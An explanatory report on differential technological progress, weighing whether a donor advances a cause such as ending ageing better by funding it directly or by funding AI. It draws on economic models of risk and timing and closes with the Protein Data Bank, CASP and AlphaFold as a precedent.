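# Advancing a cause through AI: differential progress and the choice between direct and indirect routes

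## What differential progress means, and three ways to help a cause through AI

A donor who wants to end age-related disease can fund a laboratory that studies ageing. This is the direct route, in which money or work goes to the cause itself. The donor can instead fund artificial intelligence (AI), expecting it to speed up research on ageing by more than one laboratory could. This is the indirect route, in which money or work goes to AI so that AI can advance the cause. People who want to end factory farming or prevent pandemics have the same two options.

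The argument for the indirect route grew out of an older idea, differential progress. It holds that people can sometimes change the order in which technologies arrive, and that the order matters because, for example, a vaccine does more good before an epidemic than after it. Its first advocates were concerned with dangerous technologies, and people later applied it to ageing research and farm animals.

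### Bostrom's principle

People have tried to favour protective technology since ancient times. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* suggests that the first to do so may have been the Mohists, a school in Warring States China that taught besieged cities how to defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the modern name for this approach in *Existential Risks* (2002), an article on dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

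Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could be terminal. People have some power, though, over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which he defined as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially beneficial technologies that reduce the hazards of other ones. In biology that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics as early as possible, and biological weapons as late as possible. He counted a development that helps attack and defence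 equally as neutral for security, except when the work is done by countries "we identify as responsible".

Scientists threatened with funding cuts tend to reply that cuts are futile because somebody else will do the work. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom conceded much of this in what he called the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. But funding can still change when a technology is developed, by whom and under what circumstances, and all of these matter. *Differential technological development*, a short introduction posted in 2020 to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, includes these passages. It also includes a footnote in which Bostrom remarks that almost nobody makes the futility objection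 when a government proposes to *increase* a research budget, although it would apply equally well. The remark matters for donors too, because if others would have paid for the same AI research a month later, a gift only brings that research forward by a month.

Bostrom may have been too quick to dismiss bans. Sandberg found historical failures (margarine, file sharing, recreational drugs) alongside partial successes such as the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. Bans tend to hold when the technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. None of the bans worked perfectly, but Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, replies that the locks on his house aren't perfect either and he still benefits from them. He suggests that public opposition delayed some kinds of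 nuclear technology, perhaps permanently, by making them expensive to develop. So the advice to slow dangerous technologies has some merit, though a private donor can more easily act on the advice to speed up beneficial ones.

### How the idea widened

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), thought technology was too narrow a category. A good outcome from very advanced AI seemed to them to depend also on solving problems in decision theory and value theory before such AI exists, and that work isn't technological. They proposed "differential intellectual progress", which prioritizes intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, this means that scientific, philosophical and technical work on safety should outpace work on capability, so that the first AI systems to exceed human ability are safe. Brian Tomasik,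 in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), broadened the idea further to include a more cosmopolitan outlook and better social institutions.

Michael Aird sorted out the vocabulary in a 2020 essay for Convergence Analysis, a research group. On his scheme technological development sits inside intellectual progress, which sits inside differential progress as a whole. The outermost category takes in changes that need no new ideas, such as the spread of democracy to a country where everyone has already heard of it. (The boundaries are soft. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress* entry, Bostrom's later work stretches "technology" to cover institutional designs and even ideologies, and on that usage the innermost and outermost categories nearly coincide.)

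Aird also made a distinction that matters a great deal for the donor. Differential progress, as he defined it, ranks developments by their effect on catastrophic risk, and plenty of good actions have no particular effect on it. His example was bednets, which plausibly do good by preventing infant deaths, whatever happens to humanity's long-run prospects. Ending age-related disease seems similar. Applying the idea to such causes requires a wider definition, so from here on the term means speeding up progress that reduces risk *or does good*, relative to progress that does harm, as opposed to speeding up everything. Under this definition, the reasons for wanting progress early can differ. A vaccine against an engineered virus gets much of its value from existing before the virus does, whereas a cure for ageing doesn't have to precede a particular threat and is worth having early because people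 die while they wait.

The idea reached science policy with Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*. Earlier work on responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. These authors asked funders and regulators to look at a whole portfolio of technologies and to use the ways in which one reduces the risk of another, by changing which comes first. In a summary of the preprint, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues sorted technologies into four kinds:

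- risk-increasing technologies, which do gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe;
- safety technologies, which modify a risky technology, as carbon capture does a fossil-fuel power plant;
- defensive technologies, which lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is, as a vaccine does;
- substitute technologies, which deliver similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does.

Solar power is also the best precedent for the claim that deliberate support can make a substitute arrive sooner. Sandberg notes that the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative shipments.

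The principle depends on being able to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink et al found both "sometimes viable". Their claims became more modest with revision. The working paper, *Differential technology development*, was subtitled "a responsible innovation principle", while the December 2023 version calls the idea "an innovation governance consideration", one lens among several. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), also dropped the old name.

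Nielsen's main criticism concerns foresight. He agrees that flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk. But people introduced the category to guide bets on new technologies with long-run effects, and well-informed people disagree about whether some of those technologies would raise or lower risk. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's missile shield would make an American first strike more likely, even though a missile shield sounds defensive. Bostrom has listed some forms of geoengineering as technologies to avoid, while others consider geoengineering a remedy for climate change. Nielsen leaves open whether the category is defined well enough to be useful, and asks at least for repeated, independent assessment of whatever people fund under its name.

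### From ranking technologies to ranking causes

In his 2002 list, Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, among the technologies to promote because it would help against many threats at once. It could advise on policy, and it would make progress in nanotechnology much faster, shortening the dangerous interval between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences. Getting nanotechnology first, however, would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom argued that getting superintelligence early was desirable, since humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway.

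This is the indirect route in its earliest form. A vaccine is one technology in a sequence, and AI of this kind changes how fast the whole sequence arrives. Nielsen calls the nanotechnology step "not obvious at all", because an AI that helped attackers more than defenders would make things worse. He doubts that many people today would count building superintelligence as differential technological development, and he wonders whether the 2002 judgement reflected the fears of the time. Still, he now thinks it at least plausible that using superintelligence to develop protective technologies may prove essential.

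If AI can speed up many fields, then choosing which uses of AI come first partly decides which causes advance. Later work has moved in this direction. The EA Forum entry's reading list, for example, includes pieces from 2024 and 2025 on AI tools for reducing existential risk and on AI for "epistemics", which means helping people form accurate beliefs. This reasoning assumes that one use of AI can move ahead without all the others moving equally. AI is also about as general-purpose as any technology, and Sandberg thinks the differential approach works worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. He thinks it works best where a protective technology acts directly on the problem.

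The choice matters in practice because some researchers now expect AI to make scientific progress much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a March 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, projects that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, with much longer healthy lives as one possible result. This is a forecast and does not measure how much AI speeds up medical research today.

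### Three indirect routes

"Working through AI" covers at least three activities, which can conflict with one another. The division below is this report's own; the writers discussed above do not use it.

The donor can try to speed up AI in general, for example by paying for research that makes all large AI models cheaper to train, and trust that ageing research will benefit along with everything else. Bostrom's 2002 case for early superintelligence is an example of this route, and he returned to the question of timing in a 2026 paper. Nick Beckstead (2015), in *Differential Technological Development*, tried to quantify the case for this route for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that wanted to know which sciences to accelerate. He started from a survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, in which the median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100,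 with 5 points of it from advanced AI. He spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safely developed AI would make those risks negligible as soon as it arrived. On these assumptions, bringing AI forward by a year removes about 0.16 percentage points of other risk, which is worthwhile unless losing a year of preparation raises the risk from AI by more than about 3.3 per cent of its original 5 points.

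Beckstead's illustration supposes that twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI. Losing a year of that research then adds 0.125 points of risk, and speeding up is still narrowly better. The result reverses if the risk from AI equals all the other risks combined. His break-even figure then drops to about 1.2 per cent a year, below the 2.5 per cent implied by the same halving assumption. Beckstead had little confidence in the survey figures and concluded that the net effect was unclear. His model also counts only extinction, so a donor concerned with ageing would have to add the lives that earlier cures might save.

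A second possibility is to speed up one use of AI. The donor might pay for a large, well-labelled collection of measurements from ageing human tissue, on which developers could train models that predict which drugs are worth testing. The general pace of AI would hardly change, but its benefits for ageing research might arrive some years sooner. One funder can be enough because, as Sandberg points out, it matters little if most potential backers wrongly turn down a beneficial project, provided one says yes. The weakness of this approach is that methods built for one purpose may also advance AI at large, or some more dangerous branch of biology.

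The donor can instead try to steer how AI turns out, including its safety, the values built into it, and the rules about who controls it, rather than speed it up. The standard example is a grant for alignment research, which tries to give AI systems goals compatible with human flourishing. Muehlhauser and Salamon's programme is of this type. Steering helps the fight against ageing less directly. Sandberg thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe, and such a disaster might leave no patients to treat. Steering can also mean slowing AI down. Tomasik wanted to calm the race between AI developers so that they would take fewer risks and have more time to plan, whereas a donor on the first route is trying to shorten that time. Two donors who both want to cure ageing through AI could therefore fund opposing efforts.

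All three differ from waiting. A donor who keeps the money in the bank because AI will probably solve ageing anyway is not taking an indirect route, since doing so does not change when AI arrives, how it is used, or how safe it is. A donor who postpones the laboratory for five years to equip it with better AI tools is still taking the direct route, but starting later.

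## The general form of the argument

A donor who funds AI in order to cure ageing is relying on five claims:

1. Something that AI can supply is holding the cause back.
2. The donor's effort brings that thing forward.
3. Enough of the gain passes through to the cause.
4. The dangers do not come forward by as much.
5. The result is larger than the same effort would achieve on the direct route.

If the first claim is false, better AI will not advance the cause. Ageing research seems to lack good explanations of why tissue deteriorates, and AI might help to find them. A charity that hands out bednets already knows how nets work. It mostly lacks money to buy and deliver more of them, so its donors have much less reason to look to AI.

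The second claim concerns the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier something arrives because of the donor. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of Edison and the light bulb. If he had not invented it, somebody else probably would have soon afterwards, so it is unclear whether his invention made any lasting difference. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* about farming, which people invented independently in at least five parts of the world. If a company would have built the donor's AI tool just as soon, the donor has gained no time.

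Pass-through is the share of a speed-up in AI that becomes a speed-up in the cause, after delays from trials, laws, factories and habits. It probably varies a lot between causes. If it is close to zero, AI may propose hundreds of promising drugs while patients wait as long as before, because the drugs all have to wait for the same limited clinical trial capacity.

These failures waste the donor's money. If the funding speeds up the dangers as much as the benefits, the donor may do harm, since a model that helps one person design a drug might help another design a toxin. If only the fifth claim is false, the donor has done some good but would have done more by funding the laboratory.

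### The comparison as a formula

The five claims fit into two lines:

**Indirect value** = (months of AI speed-up × pass-through × value of a month) − (months by which the danger comes forward × cost of a month)

**Direct value** = months gained directly × value of a month

The months of AI speed-up are how much earlier AI progress happens than it otherwise would. The benefit of a month is what the world gains by having the solution a month earlier, and the harm is what it loses by having the danger a month earlier.

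Suppose, for illustration, that a gift to a laboratory would bring a treatment for ageing forward by half a month. The same gift to AI would bring the relevant AI forward by two months, and 40 per cent of that gain would reach patients, so they would get the treatment 0.8 months sooner. The indirect route therefore beats the direct one by 0.3 months. If the gift to AI also brings the danger forward by two months, the donor should still choose AI only if a month of earlier danger does less than 15 per cent as much harm as a month of earlier treatment does good.

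Real donors should expect much smaller numbers. Ord guesses that bringing all of humanity's progress forward by a year might take about a year of everyone's effort, and that even a very well-placed project would gain only days. One narrow use of AI should be easier to speed up than all progress, but the months in the example are still a generous estimate.

Steering doesn't fit the formula as neatly as speeding up AI does. A grant for alignment research may not bring any cure forward. Most of its value comes from making a disaster less likely, which needs a separate term equal to the fall in the probability of disaster multiplied by the value of what the disaster would destroy. Steering that slows down a dangerous development does fit, because the number of months by which the danger comes forward is negative, and subtracting a negative amount adds to the total.

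### Arriving sooner and arriving first

In the formula every month has the same value. Whether that is realistic depends on why the donor wants the solution early.

The delay effect is the harm done in each month that a solution is late. A cure for ageing that arrives six months earlier prevents roughly six months of deaths from ageing, even if everything else also happens six months earlier. The order effect is the gain from having a protective technology arrive before the danger it protects against. A donor seeking this gain cares about the gap between the two arrival dates.

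Suppose a dangerous virus will appear within the next 24 months and is equally likely to appear at any time in that period. If a protective drug is ready in month 12, it has a 50 per cent chance of coming before the virus. If AI brings the drug forward to month 6, the chance rises to 75 per cent. But the same AI may also help the people who are making the virus. If the virus also comes six months earlier (or immediately, if it was due within six months), the drug comes first only if the virus was originally due after month 12, so the chance falls back to 50 per cent.

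If the virus had moved by only two months, the drug would have had a 67 per cent chance of coming first. A donor who left the drug in month 12 and delayed the virus by six months would have raised that chance to 75 per cent, the same as if only the drug had moved. Moving the drug forward can also have no order effect. Bringing it from month 30 to month 25 can't put it ahead of a virus that will have appeared by month 24. The drug would still help anyone who was ill in those five months, but that help counts towards delay cost.

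### When everything moves together

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied similar reasoning to progress as a whole. He was answering the common argument that contributing to further progress must be very valuable because progress has made people's lives much better and helped societies cope with their problems.

Christiano accepts that, historically, better technology has made life better at the time and led to still better technology later. But physical limits must eventually slow this progress, probably long before humanity's history is over. People living after that point will be about as well off whether their ancestors reached it in one century or the next. If someone could replace the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would be a far better time to live in, and the same events would then follow a hundred years sooner.

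Christiano argues that faster progress in general does little to leave humanity better prepared for whatever goes wrong, because people themselves create almost all the problems that could permanently change human affairs. Faster progress therefore brings on the problems at almost the same rate as the means of dealing with them, as when the virus and the drug both moved by six months. The long run depends on how fast people learn to solve problems relative to how fast they learn to create them. He judged differential progress to be about ten times as important as progress in general.

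He also concedes that if only people living in the next hundred years count, or perhaps the next five hundred, the ordinary case for progress is correct and outweighs other considerations. Faster AI would greatly benefit people alive now, but he ranks it below understanding where AI is heading, because that understanding could change the outcome, whereas speeding AI up mainly changes the timing. A donor who cares mostly about people alive now can accept his whole argument and still want faster AI.

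One reader objected that some dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, don't come sooner when technology advances faster, so a civilisation that is a year further ahead will be better prepared for them. Christiano agreed and estimated the benefit. Moving all progress forward by a year lets humanity skip one year of exposure to such dangers, so the benefit equals the chance that one of them destroys humanity in a given year, no matter how long progress continues. He put that chance below 0.01 per cent, and thought that preparing for asteroids and volcanoes directly would achieve more. The true figure may be much lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year for natural extinction risk.

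The objection seems stronger for dangers that fall short of extinction. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) uses forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people, half subject experts and half "superforecasters" with good records on short-term questions, debated catastrophic risks. The median expert gave an 8 per cent chance that by 2100 a natural pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years, and the median superforecaster gave just under 4 per cent. For engineered pathogens, the figures were about 10 and 4 per cent. Natural pandemics depend to some extent on how people farm and travel, but AI wouldn't obviously bring them forward. So a donor worried about natural pandemics can get an order effect even from speeding up everything, which is much harder to get against engineered ones.

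### Advancing all progress by a year

Ord came to a related difficulty by asking how humanity will end. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines a short burst that puts every kind of progress, moral and institutional as well as technical, permanently a year ahead of where it would have been.

Advancing all progress by a year is good if something outside human control, such as the sun burning out, sets the end date. Humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gets an extra year at the final quality of life, which could be far higher. But humanity might instead end through its own activities, for instance by inventing a weapon that destroys it shortly afterwards. In that case the end also comes a year earlier, so people live through the same history with one year missing, and the total quality of life summed over time is smaller.

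Ord gives the algebra in the longer chapter. If *v*₀ is the value of a year now, *v*τ the value of a year at the end, and *δt* the number of years gained, then the gain with a fixed end date is approximately (*v*τ − *v*₀) × *δt*. If the end date moves too, the gain is approximately −*v*₀ × *δt*, which is a loss as long as the present year is worth having. A reader suggested to Ord that the suffering on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives today, so skipping a year would be a gain even if the end came sooner. Ord replied that this could well be correct, though it is very different from the usual case for progress.

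Neither expression contains the length of the future, but the value of preventing extinction grows with it. Ord calculates that if humanity could expect a million years, most of them at a high level, advancing everything by a year would be worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near-term dangers. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. This gives donors who share his concern with the very long run a reason to prefer steering AI to speeding it up.

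The case for speed doesn't require certainty that the end date is fixed. If the final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10 per cent chance of a fixed date is enough to break even. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, adds that a civilisation which lasts until some external end has probably spread widely and governed itself well. Such worlds would then contain most of the value, so it makes sense to act as if ours is one of them. The reply also acknowledges that slowing down would be better if self-inflicted endings were 15 times as likely as external ones and the worlds with external endings were only ten times as valuable. The argument also holds only if the speed of progress doesn't affect whether humanity destroys itself, and much of the disagreement is about whether it does.

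Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more favourable to faster progress than Ord is. Ord mostly compares two particular histories, while they track the risk of catastrophe at each moment. Suppose the risk depends on the level of technology, as it might if nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist. A civilisation that gets through a dangerous level in five years rather than ten then faces half as much risk there. Faster progress raises its chance of surviving if later levels are safe enough, but if they never become safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety, which makes it more likely that later levels will be safe.

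Speed helps less if the danger comes from each new step, as in a series of experiments that might each go wrong. Doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, unless people respond by taking more precautions. In the newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

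This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks that stopping is the safe option. It is less helpful to a donor choosing among uses of AI, because the basic result assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample, in which the risk at each moment is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor. The safety factor is inversely proportional to the square of elapsed time, whatever happens to technology. If technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If someone speeds it up so that it grows faster than that, the total risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. A donor who speeds up AI while laws, inspections and vaccine factories carry on at their old pace could be in a milder version of this situation.

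### Which payoff favours which route

If the aim is to reduce the harm caused by delay, speeding up AI in general can work. A patient with heart disease benefits from an earlier treatment even if many other technologies also arrive early, provided that none of them is fatal. Speeding up one use of AI also works, and is the better choice if the donor can speed up that use much more than AI as a whole.

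Steering AI also matters to a donor who gives no weight to future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) used an economic model to estimate how much it is worth spending to prevent an AI disaster. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI was justified even if future generations counted for nothing.

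For the order effect, the donor should look for a protective use of AI that can be advanced without also advancing the danger, or for a way to delay the danger. Speeding up AI in general does little unless the danger's timing is independent of AI progress or AI helps defence more than attack. Delaying a technology is sometimes feasible. Nielsen mentions ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up.

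The order effect can also apply to decisions. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* suggests that AI tools for moral reasoning might have lasting effects if they speed up moral progress before people make irreversible choices, such as which global institutions to set up.

Clancy shows how much the answer can depend on which payoff dominates. He weighs the gains in health and income from faster science against the engineered pandemics it might bring sooner. Leaving aside the end of civilisation, he finds that faster science is worthwhile as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 per cent a year to everyone's risk of death. He estimates the added risk at about 0.04 per cent using the tournament experts' forecasts and 0.002 per cent using the superforecasters', so the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. When he includes the end of civilisation, the experts' forecasts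 reverse the result in one version of the model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' much lower forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that to reverse the result.

A donor who expects a great deal from AI should be wary of relying on the lower forecasts. Clancy uses growth in the world economy of more than 15 per cent in a year as a sign of transformative AI. The median superforecaster saw only a 2.75 per cent chance of such growth in any year before 2100, while the median AI expert said 25 per cent. Forecasters who expected so little from AI may also have underestimated how much it could help someone build a weapon.

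The order of discoveries also matters in Clancy's opening scenario. A philanthropist makes scientific institutions more effective, which brings forward a discovery that enables new bioweapons. AI would eventually have produced a defence, but it is advancing separately in company laboratories that the grants don't affect, so the defence comes no sooner. A donor who could speed up only the AI work on that defence would shorten the dangerous period instead.

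## How one use of AI can be brought forward

A donor who wants to speed up one use of AI has to fund something that helps that use much more than it helps others. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), published by Forethought, covers four ways to do this: providing data and tests, building software around existing models, supplying computing power, and removing obstacles that have nothing to do with AI. It leaves out better learning algorithms and most work on the basic architecture of models, because these improve almost every AI system at once. Its examples are mostly tools for preventing catastrophes, but a donor concerned with ageing could use the same methods.

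### What an outsider can add

Models learn from examples, and for many tasks nobody has collected good ones. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting mistakes that people have already identified, to help build an AI adviser that warns people of serious ones. They also suggest that researchers speed up the automation of their field by sharing their working notes and conversations, most of which never reach a finished paper. A developer can train an existing model further on this material, and whoever builds the next model can use it again.

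Benchmarks, or tests of performance, can matter as much as data. Developers compete for the best score, and if a computer can do the scoring, a model can practise without human help. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, improved by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. It is much less clear what counts as a good negotiation, so a donor who wanted better AI negotiators might start by paying for a way to grade them. A drawback is that training a model to do well on one test may also improve it at other things. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer tests with little of this spillover, though they think a test with some spillover can still favour its own task. They add that a prize for better tests might achieve more than collecting data directly.

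Scaffolding is software built around a finished model to improve its results. A forecasting group, for example, might write a program that gathers recent news, gets several separate estimates from a model and combines them. The next model may do as well without the scaffolding. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the work can still be worthwhile if the improvement comes at a critical time, or if the better tool produces data that developers can use to train its successors.

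Computing power matters more as AI takes over AI research. Companies already spend some of it on generating training data for the skills they want in their models. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect that changing research priorities will eventually be as easy as moving computing power between projects, which would give a few company leaders and officials much finer control over which uses of AI advance. An outsider could try to persuade them in advance to reserve a share for, say, AI safety research. The paper says that outsiders can generally pursue its methods without anyone else's agreement, which is true of creating a dataset but doesn't seem true of directing computing power that belongs to someone else.

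For some uses, the main obstacle is outside AI. A ministry won't act on an AI forecast it doesn't trust, even an accurate one. A donor could pay for a clearer interface, a record of past forecasts that officials can check, or privacy protections that some organisations require before they will use the tool. Such spending mostly raises pass-through.

### How much time there is to gain

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think companies will build most valuable AI tools soon after they become feasible, so no one could bring an important use forward by decades. But AI is attracting money and talent because there are more opportunities than people to pursue them, so extra effort on a neglected use should still gain some time. They estimate the gain at perhaps a few weeks or months for uses that are obviously profitable or fashionable. For uses that are less profitable, harder to imagine or held up by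 something else, they think it could be many months or even years. These estimates come from general reasoning about markets, not from measuring the gain in any particular case.

When the market for a tool is weak, a donor may be able to bring it forward by more time, but companies may be ignoring it because few people would use it. A donor who brings such a tool forward by two years and then finds no users has gained very little. So the largest speed-ups may often need the most spending on trust and adoption as well.

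The paper argues that even small shifts in timing could matter, for two reasons. When AI is improving quickly, a tool that lags a few months behind the best models may be much less capable than it could be. A small shift may also put a protective capability ahead of the danger it protects against, ideally with time left to build other systems on it.

The size of this order effect depends on how likely the two dates are to fall close together. In the earlier example of a virus due at a random time within 24 months, having the drug a month sooner makes it about 4 percentage points more likely to come first. If faster AI progress shortened the period of danger to six months, the same month would add about 17 points. But fast progress also shortens the donor's lead, since a new general model may soon do whatever the donor's tool does. If the lead shrinks in the same proportion, from a month to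 about a week, the gain is again about 4 points. Faster progress therefore makes small shifts more valuable only if the lead shrinks proportionally less than the period of danger.

The argument is also weaker where the benefit comes from reducing delay, because a month's delay in a treatment for ageing leads to about as many deaths whether AI is progressing quickly or slowly.

### When others catch up

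*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) lists several ways a speed-up can disappear. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. They may respond to the donor's project by doing less of the same work themselves, leaving total effort unchanged. Automation may later make the donor's work so easy to repeat that having done it early hardly matters. Or the technology may change, as it did when deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete.

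Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider these reasons to choose carefully. The market might take a year or two to adjust, and a temporary lead can be enough if it comes at the right moment. They recommend uses that companies have little incentive to build, and work that AI will be slow to automate, such as anything that needs human participants or experiments on living things. They also prefer good data to scaffolding written for one model, since the data are more likely to stay useful when the model changes. (The appendices discuss the risk of speeding up AI in general too, which a later section takes up.)

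By these standards, the collection of measurements from ageing human tissue that the donor considered at the start looks like a fairly good purchase. Tissue takes just as long to age however fast AI improves, so a late starter can't easily catch up. A chatbot that answers questions about ageing research looks much worse, because the next general model will probably do the same job.

### How well supported is the 30 per cent?

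Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend that "perhaps around 30%" of the people working on existential risk make this their focus now. They think it could easily make sense for more than half to work on related projects once AI tools of this kind are important. The post *Expanding EA's AI builder community* says the 30% passage has an "unassuming brazenness".

The case for moving in this direction is stronger than the case for the specific numbers. As AI does more of the work, people who influence what it works on will direct far more labour than they could supply themselves. The area was also under-explored in early 2025. And many people can build tools at the same time, whereas people in politics tend to compete for a small number of influential positions. These reasons seem plausible and would justify some increase from a low base, but they don't establish whether the right share is 30 per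 cent or 10. That depends on how quickly the benefit falls as more people join, and on what would be lost when they leave their present work. The paper estimates neither, and its point about neglect becomes weaker as people follow its advice. "More than half" also depends on a forecast that AI systems will at some point do a clear majority of the important work.

One sympathetic reader thought the right share was closer to 5 per cent. This reader argued that politicians and businesses would want better forecasts and negotiation tools anyway, so the main task left for people worried about catastrophe was to supply data and feedback for automating safety research, and compiling the data probably wouldn't take long. The reply was that a market for such tools would appear eventually, but the point was to get them sooner, and that one could equally expect the leading AI company to automate safety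 research out of self-interest. The disagreement is largely about how much extra effort would speed up work that would happen anyway, and neither side had data on this.

### The Protein Data Bank, CASP and AlphaFold

The best-documented precedent is the prediction of protein shapes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had wanted for decades to predict that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Determining a shape by experiment can take years. By 2020, AI could predict many shapes almost as accurately as experiments could determine them. Two long-established institutions had supplied the data and the test of accuracy.

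The data came from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of structures that researchers have determined by experiment. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 200,000 by 2022, according to the review *Protein Data Bank*. At least 60,000 structural biologists have contributed. Burley, Bhikadiya and colleagues (2022), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*, estimate that replacing the archive would cost about $20 billion, at roughly $100,000 a structure. Researchers shared their structures partly because journals and funders made depositing data a condition of publication, a requirement described in *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments*.

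The test was CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Organisers post the sequences of proteins whose structures aren't yet public, teams submit predictions for no prize money, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. In *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, John Moult, one of CASP's founders, told Chen that researchers would have spent years pursuing some ideas they were enthusiastic about if CASP hadn't shown those ideas to be "duds".

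Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, explain why the problem suited DeepMind. Like Go, it has a huge number of possibilities, a clear measure of success and plenty of data. CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100, where 70 means the overall shape is right and anything above 95 is within the accuracy of experiment. On the hardest category of proteins, the best median score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2 had learned from an archive of about 175,000 structures and used genomic databases to compare each protein with its evolutionary relatives. This comparison helps because positions that change together across related proteins often lie close to each other in the folded shape.

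*PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, written by staff of the archive's European branch, states that these advances "would not have been possible" without the archive's structures. The staff have an interest in the claim, but it is hard to dispute. However, it doesn't show how much sooner AlphaFold arrived because of any one contribution. If a donor had paid for another thousand structures in 2010, AlphaFold might have arrived hardly any sooner.

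Neighbouring problems give some indirect evidence. *A practical guide to FAIR data management in the age of multi-OMICS* notes that AlphaFold tends to do badly on antibodies, which vary widely, and on proteins with no known relatives. CASP found in 2024 that AI methods for RNA and DNA structures were usually no better than older ones, and that both failed badly when no similar structure was already known. So the same techniques did much worse where examples were scarce. But some of these problems may also be inherently harder, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data.

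The people who build the model may be easier to replace than the people who build the archive. Soon after AlphaFold 2, David Baker's group at the University of Washington released RoseTTAFold, with similar reported accuracy. *OpenProteinSet* reports that another group later retrained AlphaFold 2 from open data and scored 73.8 on 90 test cases, against 74.6 for the original. The retraining followed DeepMind's published method and used some of the original model's output, so it shows more about how quickly others can copy a success than about when they would have had the idea themselves.

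### How direct work prepared the way

Almost all the money in this case went to direct work. Structural biologists determined the structures, which would cost $20 billion to replace today, because they wanted to know them. Nobody in 1971 was trying to bring AI forward. In the 1990s governments paid for large programmes to determine structures from every protein family. Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022) recall in *The evolution of structural genomics* that the value of these programmes was controversial at the time, partly because the functions of many of the proteins were unknown. The structures later helped make the AI methods possible.

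Keeping the results in a usable form was cheap by comparison. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* puts the archive's budget at about $5 million a year. Fifty years at that rate would come to $250 million, a little over 1 per cent of the replacement cost. CASP costs even less, with a grant of $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year, according to NIH's record for *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

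A private donor can't pay for another Protein Data Bank, but might be able to add an archive and a test to direct work that others are funding, or require a laboratory that studies ageing to deposit its data as a condition of a grant. The laboratory would then contribute to both routes. The indirect route can also help the direct one. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), written from inside Google DeepMind, describes how structural biologists now use AlphaFold's predictions to speed up their experiments.

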